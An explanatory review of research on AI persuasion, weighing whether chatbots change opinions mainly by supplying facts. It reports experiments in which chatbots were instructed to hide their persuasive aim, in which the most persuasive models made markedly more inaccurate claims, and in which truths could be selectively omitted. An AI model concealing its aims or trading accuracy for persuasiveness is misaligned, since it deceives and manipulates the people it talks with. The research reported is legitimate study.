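# Is AI persuasion mainly a matter of supplying accurate information, and when does informing become persuading?

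## What is the difference between informing and persuading?

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, to change what people think or do. Researchers have recently run several large experiments in which people chat for a few minutes with a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) while it argues for one side of a political question. On average, people end the conversation somewhat closer to the model's side. Several research groups think this happens because the models supply many factual claims. If they are right, the influence looks a lot like teaching, which few people want to be protected from. Whether that comparison holds depends on how informing differs from persuading, and the difference can be defined in more than one way.

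Suppose a voter finds an unfamiliar measure on her ballot that would let the local water district borrow $40 million to replace old pipes. She leans towards no because she dislikes public debt, and she asks a chatbot about the measure. The chatbot gives her six facts. The average pipe is 70 years old, leaks waste a fifth of the water, and mains burst three times last winter. A state grant will cover a quarter of the cost if the measure passes, repayment will add about $4 to a household's monthly bill, and a neighbouring district halved its leaks after a similar project. All six are true, and after reading them she decides to vote yes.

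The voter is invented, but researchers have tested a similar situation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues. In one, Massachusetts residents talked with a persuasive chatbot about a ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbot had instructions to stay factual. Did it inform those people or persuade them?

### Four ways to draw the line

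The most familiar way to tell informing from persuading is by the speaker's aim. A librarian who lists facts because a voter asked for them is informing her, while a campaigner who lists the same facts to win a yes vote is persuading her. Researchers disagree about whether persuasion requires such an aim. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion", which does not require intent and so also covers successful teaching.

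Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions usually decides whether it aims to inform or persuade, and the same model can be used for either. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes instructions that turn an ordinary chatbot into a source of information for primary voters, with explicit constraints meant to limit false or slanted answers. In most persuasion experiments, researchers instead instruct the model to persuade people.

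Listeners care about a speaker's aim once they learn of it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy. A third saw no notice, a third saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw that label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points among people who saw the instructions. The chatbot worked the same way in all three groups, so the smaller increase came from how people received it. However, the instructions revealed the chatbot's method and concealment as well as its aim, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of disclosing the aim.

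Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a similar result in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They gave people a general warning that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Attitude change fell by roughly half. In one of their two experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this made no significant further difference.

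A different test ignores the speaker and checks whether the content is true and complete. The six facts about the pipes are true, but suppose the district still holds $15 million from its last bond that it never spent. The chatbot could leave that out without saying anything false. Good content also doesn't reliably go with a good aim. A librarian who reads from last year's leaflet wants only to inform, but passes on errors. A speaker can also aim to persuade while being required to be honest. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and into the consensus view of academic economists. Its instructions told it to choose arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasiveness, but forbade it to fabricate evidence or deceive. Such a rule still leaves the model free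 to choose which truths to mention.

We can also ask how a person's mind changed. McKenna (2024), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, asks when a persuasive strategy produces a rational change of attitude, meaning one that rests on relevant evidence and reasons. Two neighbours might hear the same six facts from the same chatbot and move equally far towards voting yes. One has weighed the leaks against the $4 a month and could explain her vote to a friend. The other remembers only that the chatbot seemed to know a lot about pipes. The aim, the content and the amount of change are the same in both cases, but only the first neighbour responded to the facts as evidence.

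It is hard to observe how a message changes someone's mind. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to isolate two possible routes: tailoring the message to the person, and using interaction to get the person to think it through. Neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Quite different treatments can evidently shift opinions by similar amounts, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to the thinking that produced it.

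The remaining test is whether the listener ends up closer to her informed opinion, meaning the one she would hold after learning the relevant facts and arguments from all sides. Informing ought to have this effect. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Science*, Argyle (2025) describes a democratic ideal in which people change their opinions in response to the better argument, and adds that this can work only if they have reliable information about many positions. The result of this test can differ from that of every other test on the list. Even a campaigner who deliberately hid the unspent $15 million has brought the voter closer to her informed opinion if knowing about the money would not have changed her mind. But if it would have decided her against the measure, then a sincere librarian who had never heard of it has taken her further away.

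### Plato on teaching and rhetoric

The overlap between persuading and teaching is an old problem. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Gorgias, a celebrated orator, tells Socrates that rhetoric is the ability to persuade judges in the courts and citizens in the assembly. Socrates replies that teachers persuade too, since someone who teaches arithmetic persuades pupils of truths about odd and even numbers. Because persuasion alone doesn't distinguish rhetoric from teaching, Gorgias has to say which kind of persuasion he means.

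In Plato's *Gorgias* (454c to 455a), Socrates distinguishes having learnt something from merely believing it. Beliefs can be true or false, but knowledge cannot be false, so the two must differ. People who have learnt something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded, so Socrates concludes that there are two forms of persuasion, one that produces knowledge and one that produces belief without knowledge. Gorgias agrees that rhetoric in courts and assemblies produces belief without knowledge. Socrates adds that this is because an orator could not teach so many people about such important matters in a short time.

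On this view, informing is a kind of persuading, so the question is whether the chatbot's persuasion left the voter with knowledge, rather than whether it informed or persuaded her. The passage is less helpful in answering that question, because its only criterion for knowledge is that it cannot be false. The voter's six new beliefs are all true, so something more would have to distinguish her from someone who knows. Socrates' practical reason also applies only partly to chatbots. A chatbot talks to one person at a time and takes questions, which an orator before a crowd cannot do, although the conversations in AI experiments still last only minutes.

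A little later, Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into accepting medicine or surgery after their doctor had failed to persuade them. Such a patient makes a good choice, probably the one a well-informed patient would make, without having learnt any medicine.

### Beliefs and attitudes

Psychologists distinguish beliefs from attitudes, which Plato's passage does not do. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the pipes are 70 years old or that repayment will cost $4 a month. An attitude is how far the person supports or opposes something, and researchers usually measure it in experiments on a scale from 0 to 100. An attitude of 65 towards the water measure cannot be true or false, though it may rest on beliefs that are.

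A simple formula shows how the two connect. Write a person's attitude as

attitude = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + *w*₃*b*₃ + …

where each *b* is a belief about what the measure would do and each *w* is how much that consequence matters to the person. A fact that changes belief *b*₁ by some amount changes the attitude by that amount multiplied by *w*₁. Suppose the voter had expected to pay $15 a month and learns that the figure is $4. If her landlord pays the water bill, the weight on that belief may be close to zero, and she can accept the correction completely without supporting the measure any more than before. Someone who opposes public borrowing on principle might do the same. Attitudes can also shift without any new belief, when a conversation makes a person care more about something she already knew, which changes a *w* and leaves every *b* alone. Real attitudes are surely messier than a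 weighted sum, but the formula is enough to show that teaching a fact and changing an opinion are separate events.

Published work often blurs the difference between beliefs and attitudes. Orchinik and Rand report their main result as a reduction in "belief change", although their participants mostly answered questions about political views, such as support for denser housing. They caution that warnings might work differently on factual beliefs, such as belief in a conspiracy theory. The experiment on economic misconceptions did measure a belief, since people had to choose which statement about the economy was correct. Behaviour is different from both. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that supplying information drives changes in attitude but not in behaviour.

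### How an experiment on AI persuasion runs

Much recent work follows the pattern of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three studies with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant passes a short writing test, gives some personal details and receives one issue at random. Participants rate their agreement with statements about their issue from 0 to 100 and explain the rating in a text box.

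The researchers then randomly choose which participants talk with a persuasive model. Those participants must complete at least two exchanges and may continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes, with no extra pay for going beyond two. The researchers steer the model through prompting, which means giving it written instructions, for instance to argue for a particular policy and use plenty of facts and evidence. They also use post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its initial text, to shape how it behaves, for instance by having it imitate conversations that changed many minds. After the conversation, participants rate their agreement with the same statements again.

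The control group has no persuasive conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI against human debaters and canvassers, the control participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This group is needed because ratings change for reasons unrelated to any argument. People reconsider, lose interest, or click a slightly different spot the second time.

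The treatment effect is the gap between the two groups at the end:

treatment effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If final agreement averages 58 among people who talked with the persuasive model and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points. The first rating does not appear in the formula, which can confuse readers. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter article on these experiments, described the measure as a before-and-after change and later printed a correction from Ben Tappin, one of the two lead authors of the 2025 study. Tappin explained that the analysis compares final ratings between the groups and uses the first ratings only to make the estimate more precise. In practice the researchers fit an equation of the form

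final rating = *a* + *t* × (1 if persuaded, 0 if control) + *c* × first rating + error

and read off *t*, the treatment effect. Random assignment already makes the groups alike on average, and the first rating soaks up much of the remaining difference between individuals.

Some studies report a before-and-after change, which is weaker evidence of persuasion than a difference between randomly assigned groups. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the model always argued against the participant's starting position, except for people near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, with or without a chatbot, and that drift would look like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their overall changes are therefore not clean estimates of persuasion. Their comparison between people with and without a warning is clean, because the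 warning was assigned at random. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 12.6 points are also a before-and-after change, since their control group talked with the persuasive chatbot too and lacked only a notice. Their solid finding is the difference between the groups.

Even a clean treatment effect is the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't separate the influence of facts, tone, courtesy and length. To find out which part matters, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomised the model's strategy and counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. They call this count information density, but claim density is a less misleading name because the count includes false claims as well as true ones.

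### The information account

The information account is the view that AI changes opinions mainly by giving people relevant facts they lacked. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) sums up the evidence for this view by saying that models seem to persuade because they can "cogently deliver large amounts of relevant evidence". But as the paper's title states, models can also convince people to believe conspiracies, so the account needs to be stated carefully. The account contains three claims, and each needs its own test.

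1. Facts do the work. Most of the treatment effect comes from relevant factual claims that were new to the listener, and not from the model's manner, its tailoring to the person or its sheer fluency. Take those claims out, keep everything else the same, and most of the effect should go.
2. The facts are accurate. The claims that change people's opinions are true, and do not merely have the form of facts.
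3. The result is better informed opinion. People end up closer to the view they would hold if they knew the relevant facts and arguments from all sides.

Stafford calls the 2025 findings good news for human rationality because models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He knows that the more persuasive models were often less accurate, but he expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, and he expects discussion, the media and fact-checkers to favour whichever case best fits the truth. He may be right, but an experiment that measures the effect of a nine-minute conversation cannot confirm a prediction about how institutions will behave over years.

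One of these claims can be true when another is false. A chatbot that invents statistics may change opinions because listeners take the statistics for facts, even though they are inaccurate. The water voter might have heard six true facts but not the one that would have reversed her decision, leaving her opinion no better informed. Economists have a formal model of something close to this, called Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) explains that the model treats persuasion as the strategic provision of information to a rational listener, who may be fully aware of the speaker's motives. In that model, the speaker persuades only by providing information, and chooses what to provide in their own interest.

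Better informed opinion is also the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can count claims and check them one by one, but to establish what an informed opinion would be, they have to decide which facts are relevant and give people all of them. Participants' own reports are a weak substitute. In the *Science* version of the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues add that persuasion also rose with how much participants felt they had learned. But the water voter would have reported learning a lot whether or not the district had $15 million in the bank.

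## Do AI systems change minds mainly by supplying facts?

The accuracy of an AI's facts would matter much less if facts were not what changed people's minds. Researchers have tested the role of facts in two ways. They have varied how many factual claims a model makes, to see whether more claims shift opinions further. They have also removed either the facts or something else from conversations, to see which removal weakens the persuasive effect.

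### Eight ways to argue

The largest experiment on the number of claims is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 language models. In each persuasive conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the information prompt was to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Five others were to tell stories, show that people like the listener already agreed, connect the policy with the listener's moral values, borrow the rhetoric of British parliamentary debates, or use deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

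The information prompt worked best, raising agreement with the model's side by 10.60 percentage points (pp) over the control group, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. Averaged across the studies, its advantage over the basic prompt was 2.29 pp, compared with 1.37 pp for the next-best strategy. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. Many political psychologists had expected the opposite because they thought facts do little to change the minds of people whose politics are part of their identity.

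Tailoring the argument to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried three methods, from showing the model a participant's initial rating and reasons to training it on conversations that included people's age, party and ideology. Together these added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no single method added more than 1 point.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify 466,769 fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts on a sample of messages agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of attitude change. One version of GPT-4o was most persuasive under the information prompt, when it made more than 25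 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

To see how far claim density could account for the differences between all their conditions, meaning every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, the researchers compared three statistical predictions of people's final attitudes. One used only initial attitudes and the study a person took part in. Another added the average number of claims in the person's condition. The third added the best available prediction of how persuasive that condition was, whatever the reason. In effect, the share that claim density explains is

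share explained = (*R*² with claims − *R*² baseline) ÷ (*R*² with everything − *R*² baseline)

where *R*² is the proportion of the variation in attitudes that a prediction captures. The answer was 44% across all conditions, and 75% among models whose post-training came from commercial developers such as OpenAI.

In a later experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85.

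### What the claim count leaves unexplained

These results show that claim density is a good guide to which AI persuaders are stronger, but they explain less about why an ordinary AI conversation persuades anyone. The average condition in the 2025 study contained 5.6 claims and moved people 9.4 pp. At 0.30 pp per claim, those claims would account for only 1.7 pp, less than a fifth of the effect. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training contained 22.5 claims and moved people 15.9 pp. Its 16.9 extra claims would account for 5.1 pp, most of the 6.5 pp gap between the two. This rough arithmetic assumes that every claim adds the same amount. If early claims count for more, as later data suggest, then 1.7 pp is too low, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

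The results for one training method raise a similar doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 pp. It also raised the number of claims, although nobody had instructed the selecting model to look for facts. The researchers reasonably count this in favour of the information account. But the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 pp each would explain about 0.35 pp of the gain. The rest must have come from much better claims or from something other than claims.

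There is also a problem with the 0.30 itself. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but they did not assign claims at random. For each prompt, we could write

treatment effect = *a* + *b* × claims + other features of the conversation + error

where *b* is what one more claim really contributes. An instruction to use facts probably changes much else about a conversation. The model may write at greater length, sound more expert and ask fewer questions. If those features also persuade, and are more common where claims are more common, a comparison between prompts will credit their influence to *b*. The strength of the correlation is uncertain too. It rests on averages for eight prompts in each of four rounds of conversations, and the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from 0.09 to 0.99. We can be fairly confident that persuasion and claim density rise together, but not that they rise in near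 lockstep.

### Slowing the AI down

If an AI's advantage comes from how many claims it can make, it should lose that advantage when it has to write like a person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 by comparing AI systems with human persuaders who had strong reasons to try hard. Both discussed the same ten British policy issues by text with members of the public, who were not told whether their partner was human. All the AI systems had the information prompt.

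| Persuaders | Preparation | Treatment effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
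| AI with no limits | Information prompt | About 13 |

The best humans could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the issues. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Even so, no individual had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average.

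Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The unrestricted AI had led the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points in that study, but the restricted version's estimated lead was 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

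Two further results suggest that information drives persuasion. People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, on how strong its arguments seemed and how much they felt they had learned from it, while their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

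The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand, at 7.0 percentage points compared with 5.4 among the better informed. We would expect this if facts have to be new to the listener to persuade, although the difference is modest.

But besides removing facts, the speed limit cut four-fifths of the words, leaving much less room for explanations, examples and replies to objections. It also gave people a minute and a half between messages, long enough to think of a counterargument. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate what they read. The experiment therefore establishes that the AI's lead comes from something about its output per minute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims in that output.

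When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. This evidence is stronger than it may look, because a computer can count words exactly but can only estimate the number of claims, and measurement error usually makes a variable seem less important. The researchers also found that the AI used fewer words that convey conviction, such as "absolutely" or "certainly", than the humans did, so confident wording cannot explain why it was more persuasive.

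The comparison between the debaters and the restricted AI fits the information account badly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 had reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. The drop from the restricted AI's 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4 or 5 is almost as large proportionally, yet the debaters were no less persuasive. Perhaps they picked better facts, or were better at the parts of an argument that aren't facts, and a count of claims doesn't measure either skill.

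### Removing one ingredient at a time

Research on conspiracy theories comes closer to isolating the effect of facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a theory of their own choosing with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%. Psychologists have often argued that people hold such theories because they meet psychological needs, such as certainty or belonging, in which case counterevidence should have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address people's actual reasons for believing.

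These experiments measure beliefs about questions such as who shot President Kennedy, rather than attitudes, so we might expect facts to account for more of the effect than they do in political persuasion.

Besides presenting evidence, a chatbot may influence people by seeming neutral, being patient and polite, or writing a great deal. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these influences by changing one feature at a time. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it. The AI summarised the theory in a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The first experiment had 1,290 participants in eight groups.

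| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told the exchange is a debate | 11.9 |
| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
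| Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, the conversation without facts, clearly weakened the effect. Among people who had started on the "true" side of the scale, 16.5% ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after the one without facts. The version that told the AI to inform rather than persuade tested whether a persuasive aim adds anything to the facts, and the researchers detected no added effect. However, the informing AI still supplied counterarguments to the participant's theory, so it did more than answer questions.

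The 2025 preprint of *Just the facts* described the effect of conversations without facts as null, but the 2026 version reports that ratings fell by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This experiment had no control group. In a second experiment, people who merely chatted about topics such as cats and dogs lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Subtracting that leaves perhaps 2 or 3 points as the effect of a conversation that offers no evidence.

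Other research suggests that people can come to doubt a theory without hearing new facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that only asked believers about their reasons and their doubts. Their conviction weakened, and so did the conviction of people who wrote reflections on their doubts without a chatbot. However, the researchers compared ratings before and after, and they chose people who had rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10, so some of the drop may be ordinary drift in the ratings.

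It is hard to remove facts from a conversation without changing anything else. The AI was told not to use evidence, counterargument or reasoning, so the result cannot separate the effect of facts from that of logic. A chatbot can weaken a theory without any new fact by pointing out that two parts of it contradict each other. Costello and colleagues also found that the AI told far more stories than in the standard conversation, used more analogies and appealed more to empathy. They were therefore comparing a chatbot that argues with one that tells stories, which may irritate someone who has just asked for a reply to their evidence. Lin and colleagues forbade facts in a similar way in their election experiments, and such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally.

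The unchanged results are also uncertain. With about 130 people in most groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points from the standard conversation, which is more than half of the whole effect. Among people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by an estimated 1.8 points less than in the standard conversation, but the 95% interval extends to 6.1 points less. That interval is just compatible with the result from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who found that a chatbot's effect halved when they showed people its instructions to persuade them and to conceal that aim.

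The short replies are more informative because their result was relatively high. These conversations were half as long as the standard ones and contained about 18 claims instead of 26. The interval rules out a loss of more than about 1.5 points. If each claim added the 0.30 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for political attitudes, the missing claims would have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. A claim may not have the same effect in both settings. Still, when an AI addresses someone's own reasons, 18 claims seem to work as well as 26.

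A second experiment, with 903 participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the effect requires a conversation. The full dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points, and a single message responding to the participant's reasons reduced it by 11.8. After adjusting for drift in the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to all of it. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require back-and-forth, though it may help.

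Conversation mattered somewhat more in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. But the conversation was also much longer and had room for more facts, so its advantage doesn't prove that dialogue itself persuades. Responding to what a particular person has said may also matter. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that a conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The comparison group included people who had read a fixed fact sheet, but also people who had discussed an irrelevant topic.

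### Does it matter who supplies the facts?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people defer to a chatbot because they think of computers as knowledgeable and impartial. If so, the facts would matter less than the machine's reputation. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. The researchers told some people that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert, and varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other unsupported beliefs by about 5, and neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

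The word "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human, and only 45% of the people who saw it described their partner clearly as human. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The results were the same when the researchers excluded those who had guessed correctly.

A more recent experiment found that the label matters a good deal. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label, though the researchers had expected the AI label to do better. Participants saw the supposed human as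 more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking with a human. Such sceptics may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them could make the human label look more persuasive than it is. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Boissin and colleagues because health is a more personal subject and because people have grown warier of chatbots. On either set of results, AI's persuasiveness does not come from a special respect for machines. Trust helps a little. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 2 more points of belief change. But even people with low trust changed their beliefs by more than 10 points.

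The same facts can have nearly twice the effect under a different label, but this need not count against the information account. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had read that the chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive. A listener who thinks a source is slanted has good reason to give its facts less weight, since a slanted source will leave out inconvenient ones. These experiments do rule out a simple version of the account in which a fact has the same effect whoever states it.

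### When asking for facts does not help

The strongest contrary evidence comes from research on political persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. The researchers compared an information prompt taken directly from Hackenburg and colleagues with a plain instruction to persuade.

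On average across the models, the information prompt had no advantage. In both experiments, it did slightly better on the minimum wage and slightly worse on tuition. But there were large differences between models. The figures below show how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
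| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok, harms GPT and has mixed results for Gemini. The gains for Claude and Grok are small relative to their margins of error, so I would put more weight on GPT's losses, which are large and appear in both experiments.

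 They are also surprising, because in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, other GPT models had gained the most from the same instruction.

Newer models may offer more facts without being asked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused the persuasion prompt and some of the issues from the 2025 study with a newer model, and counted about 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 across all conditions in the earlier study. Telling a model to use facts has less effect if it already uses many. That could explain why the instruction made no difference on average, but not why it made GPT worse.

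Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. As intended, the information prompt led to more named sources and numbers and fewer moral appeals. But conversations with more sources and numbers changed people's attitudes no more than conversations with fewer. The strategy most closely associated with attitude change was a call to action, such as a suggestion to contact a state representative, and GPT-5 made unusually many of these under the plain prompt. Telling GPT-5 to concentrate on facts may have made it do less of what was already working.

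These associations are weaker evidence than the comparison between prompts, because nobody assigned the strategies at random. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the other person has started to agree, so the agreement can cause the call to action. A conversation can also contain many checkable claims without naming a source, so a rating for sources and numbers doesn't measure how many claims were made. The choice of issues may matter too, because Hackenburg and colleagues covered hundreds of issues, many of them obscure, whereas most Americans have heard arguments about the minimum wage and immigration for years.

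So the information prompt does not reliably make every model more persuasive on every issue. This undermines the idea that more facts always mean more persuasion. It is weaker evidence against the claim that facts matter, because models given the plain prompt were also free to use them.

### Why might more claims persuade more?

Suppose that claim density really does increase persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons and say that their data cannot distinguish between them.

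Each new fact might change one of the beliefs behind an attitude, and the changes would add up. The water-district voter's view would shift a little after hearing about the leaks, and a little more after hearing about the state grant.

Or most claims might do nothing, and a longer list might just be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. If each claim has a probability *p* of being that one, the chance that a conversation with *n* claims contains at least one is

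1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of changing a voter's mind, the chance that at least one does is 46% with twelve claims and 85% with 37. She might be unmoved by every claim until she learns that her bill will rise by only $4.

Or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without taking in their content. The voter would then be swayed because the chatbot made six points, whatever those points were.

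The available evidence counts against the simplest version of adding up, in which each claim adds the same amount of persuasion. The 2026 experiments plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with as much extra persuasion as going from 20 to 40. These diminishing returns fit the idea that more claims give more chances to hit on the right one. They also fit adding up, if the best claims tend to come first or people stop paying attention.

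The conspiracy experiments suggest that relevance matters as well as quantity. The AI was given each person's reasons at the start, and it was just as persuasive when it made a third fewer claims. The small benefit of personalisation in the political experiments is compatible with this, because age and party are poor guides to which fact will matter to someone. People also often say what is bothering them in a conversation of several turns, so even a model with no personal data can adjust.

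The information account depends heavily on which explanation is right. If claims add up, or if one of them settles the question, people are responding to the content of the facts. If people respond to the number of claims, the content matters little, and any list that looked equally impressive would work as well. A chatbot that recited twenty true but irrelevant facts about water pipes would then persuade a fair number of people, whereas it would persuade almost nobody under the first two explanations.

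## Do the facts have to be true, and can true facts mislead?

The factual claims AI uses to change people's minds need not be true, though most seem to be. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access score each factual claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its scores on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

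### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how several changes to a model affected both persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (pp) | Share of claims that were accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model expects to persuade most (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
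| Training on conversations that changed many minds (open-source models) | +0.3, possibly zero | +4.9 |

The information prompt also reduced accuracy, even though it asked for high-quality facts. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in one study and 10 in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average of 16%.

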